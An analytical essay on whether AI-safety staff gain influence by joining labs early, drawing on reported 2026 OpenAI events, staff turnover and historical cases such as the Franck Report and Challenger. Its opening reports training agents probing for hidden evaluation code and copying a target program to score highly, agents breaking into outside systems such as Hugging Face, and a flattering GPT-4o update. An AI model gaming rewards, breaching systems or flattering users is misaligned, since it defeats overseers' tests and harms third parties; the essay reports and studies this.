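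The same is true of training. In one run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents learned to probe their environment for hidden files and evaluation code, and sometimes earned rewards for it. One copied the program it was meant to recreate and received a high score. This behavior resulted from how people had designed the tasks and the scoring, not from a meeting where someone approved it.

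Written thresholds matter too. OpenAI could respond to Astra within a day because it had already described what a Critical model would be able to do. But someone still had to judge whether the new safeguards were good enough to release the model, because OpenAI's framework cannot settle that by itself.

The strongest evidence against the rival view is the timing of OpenAI's reforms. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Until the attack, OpenAI had not extended it to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its strongest models use tools. A safety researcher who had asked for this in May would probably have got much less. The incident made the change possible, as people who expect a few important moments would predict. A researcher who had already designed the monitors would have been much better placed to benefit than one who had only waited.

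David Robinson would look for earlier causes. In the resignation essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he puts culture ahead of rules and writes that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. On this account, the choice that mattered most was whom to hire. People with that background might plausibly have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, but this is only a guess.

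### What would tell the two views apart

The most useful evidence would be a record of each decision, including the test results, the written rules, what each side recommended and what the leaders chose. If an outsider could predict most of the choices from the results and rules alone, the earlier work would have mostly determined them. Who was at the meeting would matter more if leaders often changed their minds after hearing an argument. OpenAI could publish how often its leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations without revealing anything about its models. Embedded evaluators could also keep the full record if the companies let them attend the meetings.

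The order of events would help show whether the researchers' persuasion mattered for GPT-6.1 Astra. It probably did if they objected before the worrying test results came in. If the model had already failed a test that the company had agreed to respect, the researchers were mostly reporting what everyone could see.

Comparing companies would also help. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. OpenAI paused much of its training, Anthropic paused some of its environments, and Google took months to disclose its break-ins. Part of the difference must come from the incidents, since the attack on Hugging Face was by far the largest. The rest could come from the companies' rules or their staff, and outsiders currently can't separate the two.

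## Whether people hired early keep their trust and authority

Safety staff had several chances to be heard on the many decisions of 2026, but only if they still had their jobs and their leaders' trust when each decision came. OpenAI has the longest public record of safety leaders joining and leaving, which is discouraging for anyone who plans to join a company years before a decisive moment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept their safety leaders for longer.

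### OpenAI's safety leaders since 2020

OpenAI has divided its work on catastrophic risk among several teams. Its alignment researchers, including the superalignment team, tried to make future models do what people intend. Preparedness measures dangerous capabilities, Safety Systems builds protections into released models, and Mission Alignment was meant to keep the company committed to its founding purpose.

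| Leader | Post | Time in post | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research, with a leading part in safety work | Until December 2020 | Left with colleagues to found Anthropic |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, then co-lead of superalignment | January 2021 to May 2024 | Resigned over the company's priorities and joined Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-lead of superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Resigned six months after voting to remove Altman, then founded another company |
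| Aleksander Madry | Head of Preparedness | October 2023 to July 2024 | Moved to work on AI reasoning |
| John Schulman | Head of alignment after Leike | May to August 2024 | Left for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment research |
| Lilian Weng | Head of Safety Systems | 2023 to November 2024 | Resigned after about seven years at the company |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Head of Preparedness | Mid-2024 to 2025 | Moved to other work, later recruiting |
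| Josh Achiam | Head of Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Became chief futurist when OpenAI disbanded the team |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of Safety Systems | Late 2024 to July 2026 | Left during a reorganisation |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Head of Preparedness | From February 2026 | Accounts differ on whether OpenAI disbanded his team in July |
| Mia Glaese | Vice president of research and safety | From July 2026 | Took over when OpenAI merged the two |

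The group that left OpenAI with Dario Amodei included his sister Daniela, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Amodei has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to gather people you trust and pursue your own. Kaplan and McCandlish each later served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so they gained formal authority over dangerous models by leaving OpenAI.

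Eight people in the table took up their posts after 2020 and have since left them. Only Leike stayed in post for more than two years. Madry, Quiñonero Candela and Achiam lost the authority that came with their posts but stayed at the company in other jobs, so a count of resignations would miss them.

Joining early helped some people rise. Heidecke joined in 2021 and succeeded Weng, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). But OpenAI gave the Preparedness job to an outsider, Scandinaro, who had spent nine months at Anthropic and almost three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. OpenAI had advertised the post only two months earlier, according to Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (2026). This weakens the claim that a company in a hurry will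 not give a newcomer an important position.

The timing of Heidecke's exit also counts against the waiting argument. News of it came on 11 July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face. The company discovered the break-in nine days later, while it was still settling into a new safety leadership. Heidecke had spent five years earning trust at OpenAI but missed the largest safety incident in its history by days.

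Not all of this turnover is about safety. PYMNTS describes Heidecke's departure as part of a larger leadership shake-up, and many other senior people have left OpenAI since 2023. Any leader might struggle to keep the same job for five years at a company that changes so fast. This explanation reflects better on OpenAI, but the turnover is still a problem for safety staff who need to be there in the 2030s.

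### The superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (2024) describes this as 20% of the company's total compute, but the team's share of that total would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips.

When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that his safety team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model, and that it would be fine if this delayed releases. OpenAI disbanded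 the team and spread its work across the company.

OpenAI promised the team compute publicly. A co-founder helped lead the team, which worked on exactly the danger that people who make the waiting argument have in mind, but it lasted ten months. Outsiders could not check how much compute the team received, and no one at OpenAI had the power to make the company provide it.

Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI, including two whom the company had dismissed. It also found that, of the ten people who had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of grants for superalignment research, excluding administrative and communications staff, three were still at the company five months later. In August 2024 Kokotajlo, a critic who had himself left, told Fortune that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had gone, leaving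 about 16 of roughly 30. His number depends on whom he counted, but it fits the other evidence.

The fight over Altman probably contributed to the departures. In November 2023, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Transformer notes that Leike, Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe appear not to have signed. All four had left within six months. They might have left anyway, but staff who have earned the trust of one set of leaders can lose their standing quickly in a power struggle.

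### The October 2026 dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had gained influence at OpenAI quickly. Korbak and Balesni joined only after leading a 2025 paper together on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works through a problem. The paper argued that companies should preserve the ability to read this reasoning because it gives people a rare view of how AI agents make decisions. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

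The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version with Greenblatt, and says that OpenAI had authorised this and that he had removed company secrets.

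Korbak and Balesni were investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR. There was friction over how much METR could see. Glaese wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outside groups, while Korbak said internally that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him through OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

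On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Later that month security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to auto-delete messages. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

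Each of them describes a different explanation:

- Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. In his post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he objected that "talking to METR was my job".
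- Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies it and calls the stated reason "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
- Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she asked for its removal nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and she says she reported it at once.

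On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, let its safety researchers talk openly with the rest of the field, and set clear rules on working with outside organisations. In the letter they denied being the source for The Information, and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they acted "within the working norms of the time".

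OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints in full. They said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the letter on auditors and monitoring. OpenAI also told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR, which contradicts what Korbak says he heard.

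OpenAI's position has some merit. The design of its models is among its most valuable secrets, and employers often keep personnel matters private. The company told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's email access in itself. The researchers themselves claim in their letter that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*. If OpenAI had wanted to punish people for their views on safety, it could have dismissed many others.

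The researchers' best argument is that they cannot answer an accusation nobody has spelled out. OpenAI did better on this point in 2024, when it dismissed Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He disputed the charge too, but he knew what it was. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said that human resources had earlier given him an official warning for sending the board a memo about security.

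The public evidence does not show who is right. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes a later post in which Balesni said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia". That is plausible, because OpenAI had a leak to trace and looked at people whose work brought them into contact with outsiders under rules that were apparently unclear. Safety staff who help outside evaluators will often be in that position, whatever the company thinks of their opinions.

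OpenAI paused training on 20 September, halted GPT-6.1 Astra on the 28th and resumed training on 1 October, the day it dismissed the three. No public evidence connects these events, but two people who knew the Hugging Face incident especially well were under suspicion for much of the time the company was deciding what to do about successor models. Even if they kept their access until the last day, their advice probably counted for less.

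The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but in November OpenAI signed METR as one of four assessors. The conditions are tighter than the researchers wanted, however. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties.

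### Longer careers elsewhere

Anthropic's most senior safety-minded people have largely stayed. Amodei has run the company since 2021. When its Responsible Scaling Officer changed in 2024, one co-founder succeeded another. Leike has led alignment research there since leaving OpenAI. At Google DeepMind, Shane Legg has stayed since co-founding the original company in 2010, and Rohin Shah, who joined in 2020, was leading its work on AGI safety and alignment in 2025.

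Retention figures for whole companies differ less. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If those rates continued, roughly 64% of people who joined Anthropic four years before a decisive moment would still be there when it came, compared with 45% at OpenAI. These estimates cover all employees, and safety staff at OpenAI seem to have left faster, at least in 2024.

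The founders' views are the most obvious difference. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how a company should handle dangerous AI, so its safety staff rarely have to convince their chief executive that the danger is real. Sutskever, an OpenAI founder, also worried about superintelligence, but he lost his influence after he turned against Altman. Agreeing with the person in charge protects people more than being a founder does. Kaplan's and Legg's long service may therefore show little about what would happen if they seriously disagreed with their chief executives over a release.

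A formal role may matter too. Kaplan's approval is part of Anthropic's procedure, whereas OpenAI's superalignment team had a research budget and no say over releases. But Legg's council at Google DeepMind only recommends measures, and he has stayed longer than anyone, so people clearly stay for other reasons.

The effect of company size and ownership is harder to judge. Google is by far the largest of the three, and its search and advertising revenue means Google DeepMind does not have to raise money on the strength of its next model. OpenAI changed its structure to raise tens of billions of dollars, which gave its leaders more reason to put products first. This explanation fits Anthropic less well, since it has also raised enormous sums and went public in November 2026 without losing its founders.

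The three records may also not be independent. Amodei's group, Leike and Schulman all moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Each move made OpenAI's retention look worse and gave Anthropic experienced staff who had found a company that suited them better. A safety researcher choosing between the two today therefore can't assume that Anthropic would have kept the same people happy if they had started there and had nowhere else to go.

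People hired early may stay at a company without keeping their influence. Anthropic's founders were still in charge when it dropped its promise to pause, and one of the people who had helped design such policies led the revision. Legg was still in his post at Google when the company took months to disclose the Gemini break-ins. Outsiders cannot tell whether these leaders agreed with the decisions or argued against them and lost.

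### Losing standing without leaving

A person can keep the same job and still find that fewer people listen. One cause is hiring, which can leave safety staff a small minority. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four labs in 2026, or roughly 3%. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes Wang's guess that the 1,386 people who signed the July petition made up 8 to 10% of all frontier-company employees. That is also a small minority, though many people who want a slowdown do not work on safety.

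Growth alone can weaken the influence of worried employees, as happened at OpenAI. The company had about 770 employees in November 2023, so the nearly 400 who reportedly signed the petition would have been more than half its staff then, enough to alarm any chief executive. By 2026 they were a minority, although OpenAI probably had far more worried employees than ever before.

Growth also makes it harder for early employees to influence decisions. At a small company, an early employee can know nearly everyone involved in a launch and can raise a concern with the chief executive in person. After a few thousand more hires, the same employee has to go through managers who joined for other reasons and have never seen the employee's judgement proved right. Early staff can make up for this by being promoted, as Heidecke was, but there are only a few senior safety posts, and the table shows how long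 people tend to keep them.

Safety staff can lose standing faster through reorganisation. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, the AGI Readiness team that October, when its leader Miles Brundage left, and Mission Alignment in February 2026. The Financial Times reported that it had also disbanded Preparedness in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Members of a dissolved team may all keep their jobs, but they lose a leader who can speak for them at senior meetings and a budget that nobody else can spend.

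The July merger of research and safety is more debatable. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reports that one executive now has charge of both. This could help, because the Hugging Face attack grew partly out of how people had designed training tasks, and safety staff who work alongside those people have a better chance of noticing such problems early. But when a safety concern would delay a research project, the executive can settle the matter before the chief executive hears of it. Whether the merger strengthens safety staff depends heavily on Glaese, and the next reorganisation could replace her.

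The third way is to lose access to information, which people may not notice because nobody announces that they have stopped inviting a colleague to a meeting. Companies have good reasons to restrict access, since rivals and governments want to steal their methods, but safety staff often need the most sensitive facts. For example, whether people can still read a model's reasoning depends on its architecture, and OpenAI guards its architectures so closely that it searched employees' phones to find a leak. Even Anthropic's generous agreement with METR excludes model architectures from what employees may share.

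Rogero predicted that companies would tighten access as the stakes rose, and the events at OpenAI are some evidence for this. Balesni's experience is evidence against it, because until September he could take a proposal about the company's most secret designs to its chief scientist, though a person can lose that kind of access in a week.

### What the public record leaves out

All of this evidence is biased toward departures. Resignations make news, especially angry ones, but a researcher who privately talks an executive out of a bad idea leaves no public record. If ten people had each prevented one reckless release at OpenAI since 2020 and then kept working there, the table above would look the same. Shah's influence at Google DeepMind is known outside the company mostly because Nanda, who works for him, described it in an interview.

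The record probably also misses some safety staff who lost influence. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, so some who left quietly may have had the same complaints as Leike. Staff whom managers have sidelined have little reason to say so publicly while they still hope to regain influence, and outsiders can't tell people who have stopped raising concerns from people who have none.

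A better measure would follow everyone a company employed on safety in a given year and record who had left, who had moved to other work, and who still took part in decisions about releases. Transformer's ten grant contributors are a very small sample of this kind, but Transformer chose them after the departures had drawn its attention. The companies have the data to do this properly, and an applicant could reasonably ask for the figures before accepting a job.

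## Whether insiders speak up when the moment comes, and are heard

An insider who has kept their job and the leaders' trust until a decisive moment still has to object, and someone with the power to act has to listen. Patience may help, because colleagues take a proven insider more seriously than a stranger, but insiders may also get into the habit of keeping quiet.

### Credit with the group

The best theoretical reason for patience comes from the social psychologist Edwin Hollander, who wanted to explain why leaders seem to follow their group's norms closely and yet have more freedom than anyone else to change them (*Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, 1958). In his account, a newcomer first builds up "idiosyncrasy credit" by doing what the group expects and being good at its work. This credit is the goodwill that lets a person behave unusually before the others punish it. Unusual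 behaviour uses it up, and serious or frequent offences use up more. If it runs out, the group pushes the person out or stops treating them as a member.

Members earn credit for competence at the group's main task and for other qualities, such as being good company or having high status elsewhere. Hollander also suggested that someone with high standing loses less credit than a marginal member does for the same offence. By this reasoning, which is very close to the waiting argument, an AI researcher who has spent two years helping launches go well could oppose a release and keep some influence, while a newcomer who did the same would lose theirs.

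But the paper proposes a theory and reports no experiment of its own. Hollander was describing face-to-face groups, and for simplicity he assumed everyone had belonged for the same time. He guessed in a footnote that length of membership matters, but not linearly, so the theory gives no reason to think that ten years at a company are much better than two. He also acknowledged that someone with plenty of credit might never use it. In his model, the wish to belong discourages people from using their credit, and people who work hard to earn credit presumably feel that wish strongly.

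A person has separate credit with each group. A memo against a launch might raise a researcher's credit with the safety team and lower it with the executives who have to approve the delay. Status also brings new expectations. Hollander thought a leader whose group wants new ideas could lose status by sticking to safe ones. A head of safety who never objects could lose status in the same way, because objecting is part of the job.

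Phillips (2001), in the American Journal of Sociology, describes studies which found that middle-ranking members of a group conform most. People at the top feel secure enough to deviate and people at the bottom feel free to, but those in between value their membership without feeling sure of it. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic after four months, was near the bottom in this sense. Someone who joins early and waits for the decision has to pass through the middle, and may still be there when it comes.

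### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, asked in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) why so many able officials who doubted the war had so little effect on it. Part of his answer was "effectiveness", the mixture of training, style and connections that makes others listen to an official.

An official who wants to stay effective has to choose which policies to fight. Thomson thought the temptation to give way on one issue to keep influence over later ones was overwhelming, even for rich and famous people whose place in history was secure. Resigning looked even worse than objecting, because someone who stays may prevent a few bad things. The same reasoning applies just as well to the next issue, so each silence seems sensible, and an official can protect their influence for years without using it. Hollander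 could also be right, since a person may gain more freedom to dissent every year while becoming less inclined to do it.

Officials who did speak could become harmless, a process Thomson called the "domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues made him their official devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good about having fought and the others about having listened, while the escalation went on. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted enjoying it when his own boss called him his "favorite dove". But he conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner.

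Doubters also ended up defending the policy, because their superiors thought they were the best people to calm the critics. One of Thomson's colleagues at the White House spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and argued unsuccessfully for a question mark after the title. Remmelt Ellen similarly worries that safety teams make a company look responsible. As Vietnam became more important, senior generalists took over and specialists lost access. In a crisis, the generalists considered briefing papers too sensitive for the specialists even to review. If AI companies behave like this, safety researchers will have less influence over a question the more important it is.

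The economist Albert Hirschman discussed Thomson's essay in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Complaints have more force when the person might leave. Hirschman argued that a tame dissenter has given up the threat of leaving. Colleagues know what the dissenter will say and that the dissenter will stay, so they can discount the objection in advance.

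Hirschman also saw that leaving can get harder as an organisation does more harm. A customer who stops buying a bad car no longer suffers from it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, and can come to believe that the worse things get, the more important it is to stay. An employee who thinks AI may kill everyone is in the same position, because resigning would not protect them. The belief may be correct, but employees would find it just as convincing at a company where staying achieved nothing.

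Carlsmith arranged his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic, and precautions like this keep the threat of leaving credible. Employees can also check how often they have voiced their disagreements. Someone who has disagreed with several decisions in a year and objected to none is probably in the trap already.

### Chicago's scientists in 1945

Some experts object promptly and still fail to change the decision. The scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had worked on the atomic bomb largely because they feared Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

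The committee had a scientific panel of four physicists: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who oversaw the work in Chicago. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes the panel as the connection between the scientists and the policy makers. Compton told the Chicago staff about the committee's findings on 2 June, and within nine days seven of them had written a reply, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). It argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and could ruin the chance of international control. It also predicted that other countries might have bombs within ten years, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later.

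The group wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city (Wellerstein (2012), *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*). James Franck, the Nobel laureate who chaired the group, took the report to Washington on 12 June. Two days later Compton brought copies to the other members of the panel at Los Alamos. The panel described both sides of the argument but favored using the bomb, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" (reproduced in Ptak (2008)). According to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, the Interim Committee met again on 21 June and reaffirmed its decision. Franck's group had addressed the report to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, but there is no clear evidence that he read it.

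The scientists conceded in their opening paragraph that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy" (Franck and colleagues). AI safety staff would have the same problem, because a chief executive can accept everything they say about a model and still reply that competition with China is outside their expertise.

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, to poll the staff. Daniels (1945) reported in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he had taken the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them individually to some of their people. According to Ptak, 150 of about 250 scientists answered.

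| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
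| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Gizmodo notes that people read these figures in opposite ways. About 85% preferred something other than immediate use in the most effective military way, but 87% accepted full use at least as a last resort. The most popular answer was also ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a base full of people. Someone who already wanted to bomb Hiroshima could read that answer as support. Staff who hope to influence a decision with a survey or petition should word it so that leaders cannot read it as approval.

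Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start American work on the bomb, tried to reach Truman directly. His *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) had 69 co-signers, although Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* gives a total of 88 signatures. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had first made the terms of peace public and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer blocked the petition at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had it classified and made sure Truman did not see it, according to the Boston broadcaster WGBH. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

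The Chicago scientists avoided Thomson's trap by objecting in writing, within days, and mostly through official channels. But they heard about the decision only after the committee had made it, and their documents had to pass through people who disagreed with them. The four physicists who had access had earned it, much as the waiting argument recommends, and they advised using the bomb. Leaders choose which experts to trust, and they may well choose those who tend to agree with them. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects safety staff to oppose their employer simply because of their role.

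Many other scientists hardly considered the question. Richard Feynman told the BBC late in his life that, in the race to finish, he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Joseph Rotblat, a rare exception, left Los Alamos in late 1944, when it seemed that Germany was not building a bomb.

### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They worried that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the booster joints, and make them slower to close gaps. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had got past some of them and left soot behind. Thiokol expected the joints to be at about 29°F (−2°C) the next morning.

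That evening Thiokol's engineers explained this to NASA in a conference call. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the seals colder than 53°F. NASA's booster managers objected that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so cold was apparently not the only cause. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by keeping to its recommendation.

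Instead, its managers asked for five minutes off the line, which became about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and got little response. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The engineers in the room had no vote. Mason, Lund and two other executives, Calvin Wiggins and Joe Kilminster, voted unanimously to launch.

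Kilminster went back on the line, gave NASA the new recommendation and signed it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, declined to sign and kept arguing for a delay. The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch never heard that Thiokol had at first advised against it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

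The engineers were right about the danger, but they presented their evidence badly. Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which included both a cold one and a warm one. The presidential commission that investigated the accident made the pattern obvious by adding the flights without damage. Hot gas had damaged seals on three of the 20 launches with seals at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, and on all four of the colder launches. The data for this comparison already existed on the night of the call. Someone at an AI company should therefore work out what would count as convincing evidence long before a launch, as Neel Nanda recommends for technical fixes.

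Boisjoly had also tried to use his influence earlier. In July 1985 he warned his managers in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe and loss of life, and he later complained that the team working on the problem could not get the resources it needed. This was roughly what people who favour acting early would advise, but it wasn't enough.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that engineers and managers had together come to accept damaged seals as normal over several years, because each shuttle returned safely. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and she rejects the usual story that managers knowingly gambled with lives. Her account helps explain why the objection on the last night sounded so weak. People who had agreed that earlier flights were safe enough now wanted a new temperature limit, and NASA could reasonably ask what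 had changed. A safety researcher who approves five releases with poor monitoring in order to object to the sixth should expect the same question.

### A Soviet submarine in 1962

Vasili Arkhipov is the most popular example of someone whose presence prevented a disaster. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small practice charges to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was extremely hot, its batteries were running down, and nobody on board could reach Moscow.

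According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on B-59, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. The political officer and Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, then talked to Savitsky until he calmed down, and the submarine surfaced. Arkhipov and Savitsky held the same rank. Arkhipov had also served on K-19 during a reactor accident the year before, which may have given him unusual standing with the crew.

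The evidence for this is thin. Orlov's account became widely known only about 40 years later, and other Soviet submarine officers doubted that Savitsky had given such an order. Arkhipov himself placed the dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired close to it, and the captain could have mistaken this for an attack. Orlov describes a conversation, though popular retellings often have three officers voting, with Arkhipov alone against. It is unclear whether any vote took place, or whether the rules required Arkhipov's consent.

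Even if Orlov was right, Arkhipov's example gives only modest support to the waiting argument. He had earned trust and was present for the decision, but he had not taken the job in the hope of restraining a captain. The navy happened to send him on that submarine rather than one of the three others in the group. An AI company can plan for such luck only by having many sensible people in many positions, which is closer to an argument for good hiring in general than for a few people waiting for one critical decision.

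### The launch of GPT-4o

The best-known early example from an AI company had much lower stakes. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the month Jan Leike resigned. The Washington Post reported that July that members of the safety staff had felt pressured to fit the tests for catastrophic risk into about a week, and that the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

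Nobody has shown that GPT-4o was too dangerous to release. OpenAI's published assessment that August rated its overall risk as medium, which the company's rules allowed. So the case is poor evidence that leaders ignore correct warnings, but good evidence that a fixed release date can leave staff too little time to find out whether a warning is needed.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI admitted that before the launch some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had gone ahead because its measurements and a trial with a small group of users looked good, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to treat such concerns as a possible reason to block a launch, even when its measurements looked good.

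Since then OpenAI has given its board committee the power to delay releases, signed agreements with outside assessors and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns. But the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers who once had months to assess a model now had days. OpenAI's framework of the same month also lets the company relax its requirements in some circumstances if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

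### Why some objections succeed

These cases are famous because something terrible happened or nearly did, so they cannot show how often insiders are heard. If an engineer talked a manager out of a bad launch in 1984, no disaster followed for a commission to investigate. People also forget warnings that turned out to be wrong. If most risky launches draw an objection from some engineer, a few objections will look prophetic afterwards. The cases are more useful for comparing what helped or hindered the people who objected.

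| Case | Formal authority of those with doubts | Time available | Quality of evidence | Who had to prove their case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1945 | None | Two months before Hiroshima, but after the committee had decided | Good arguments about the future that nobody could test | The scientists who wanted a demonstration |
| B-59, 1962 | Disputed | Probably minutes | Very poor on both sides | Probably the captain, if he wanted to fire |
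| Challenger, 1986 | The engineers had no vote, though their company could have stopped the launch | One evening | Strong but badly presented | The engineers who wanted to wait |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Advisory | About a week for the main tests | Limited by the schedule | In practice, the testers |

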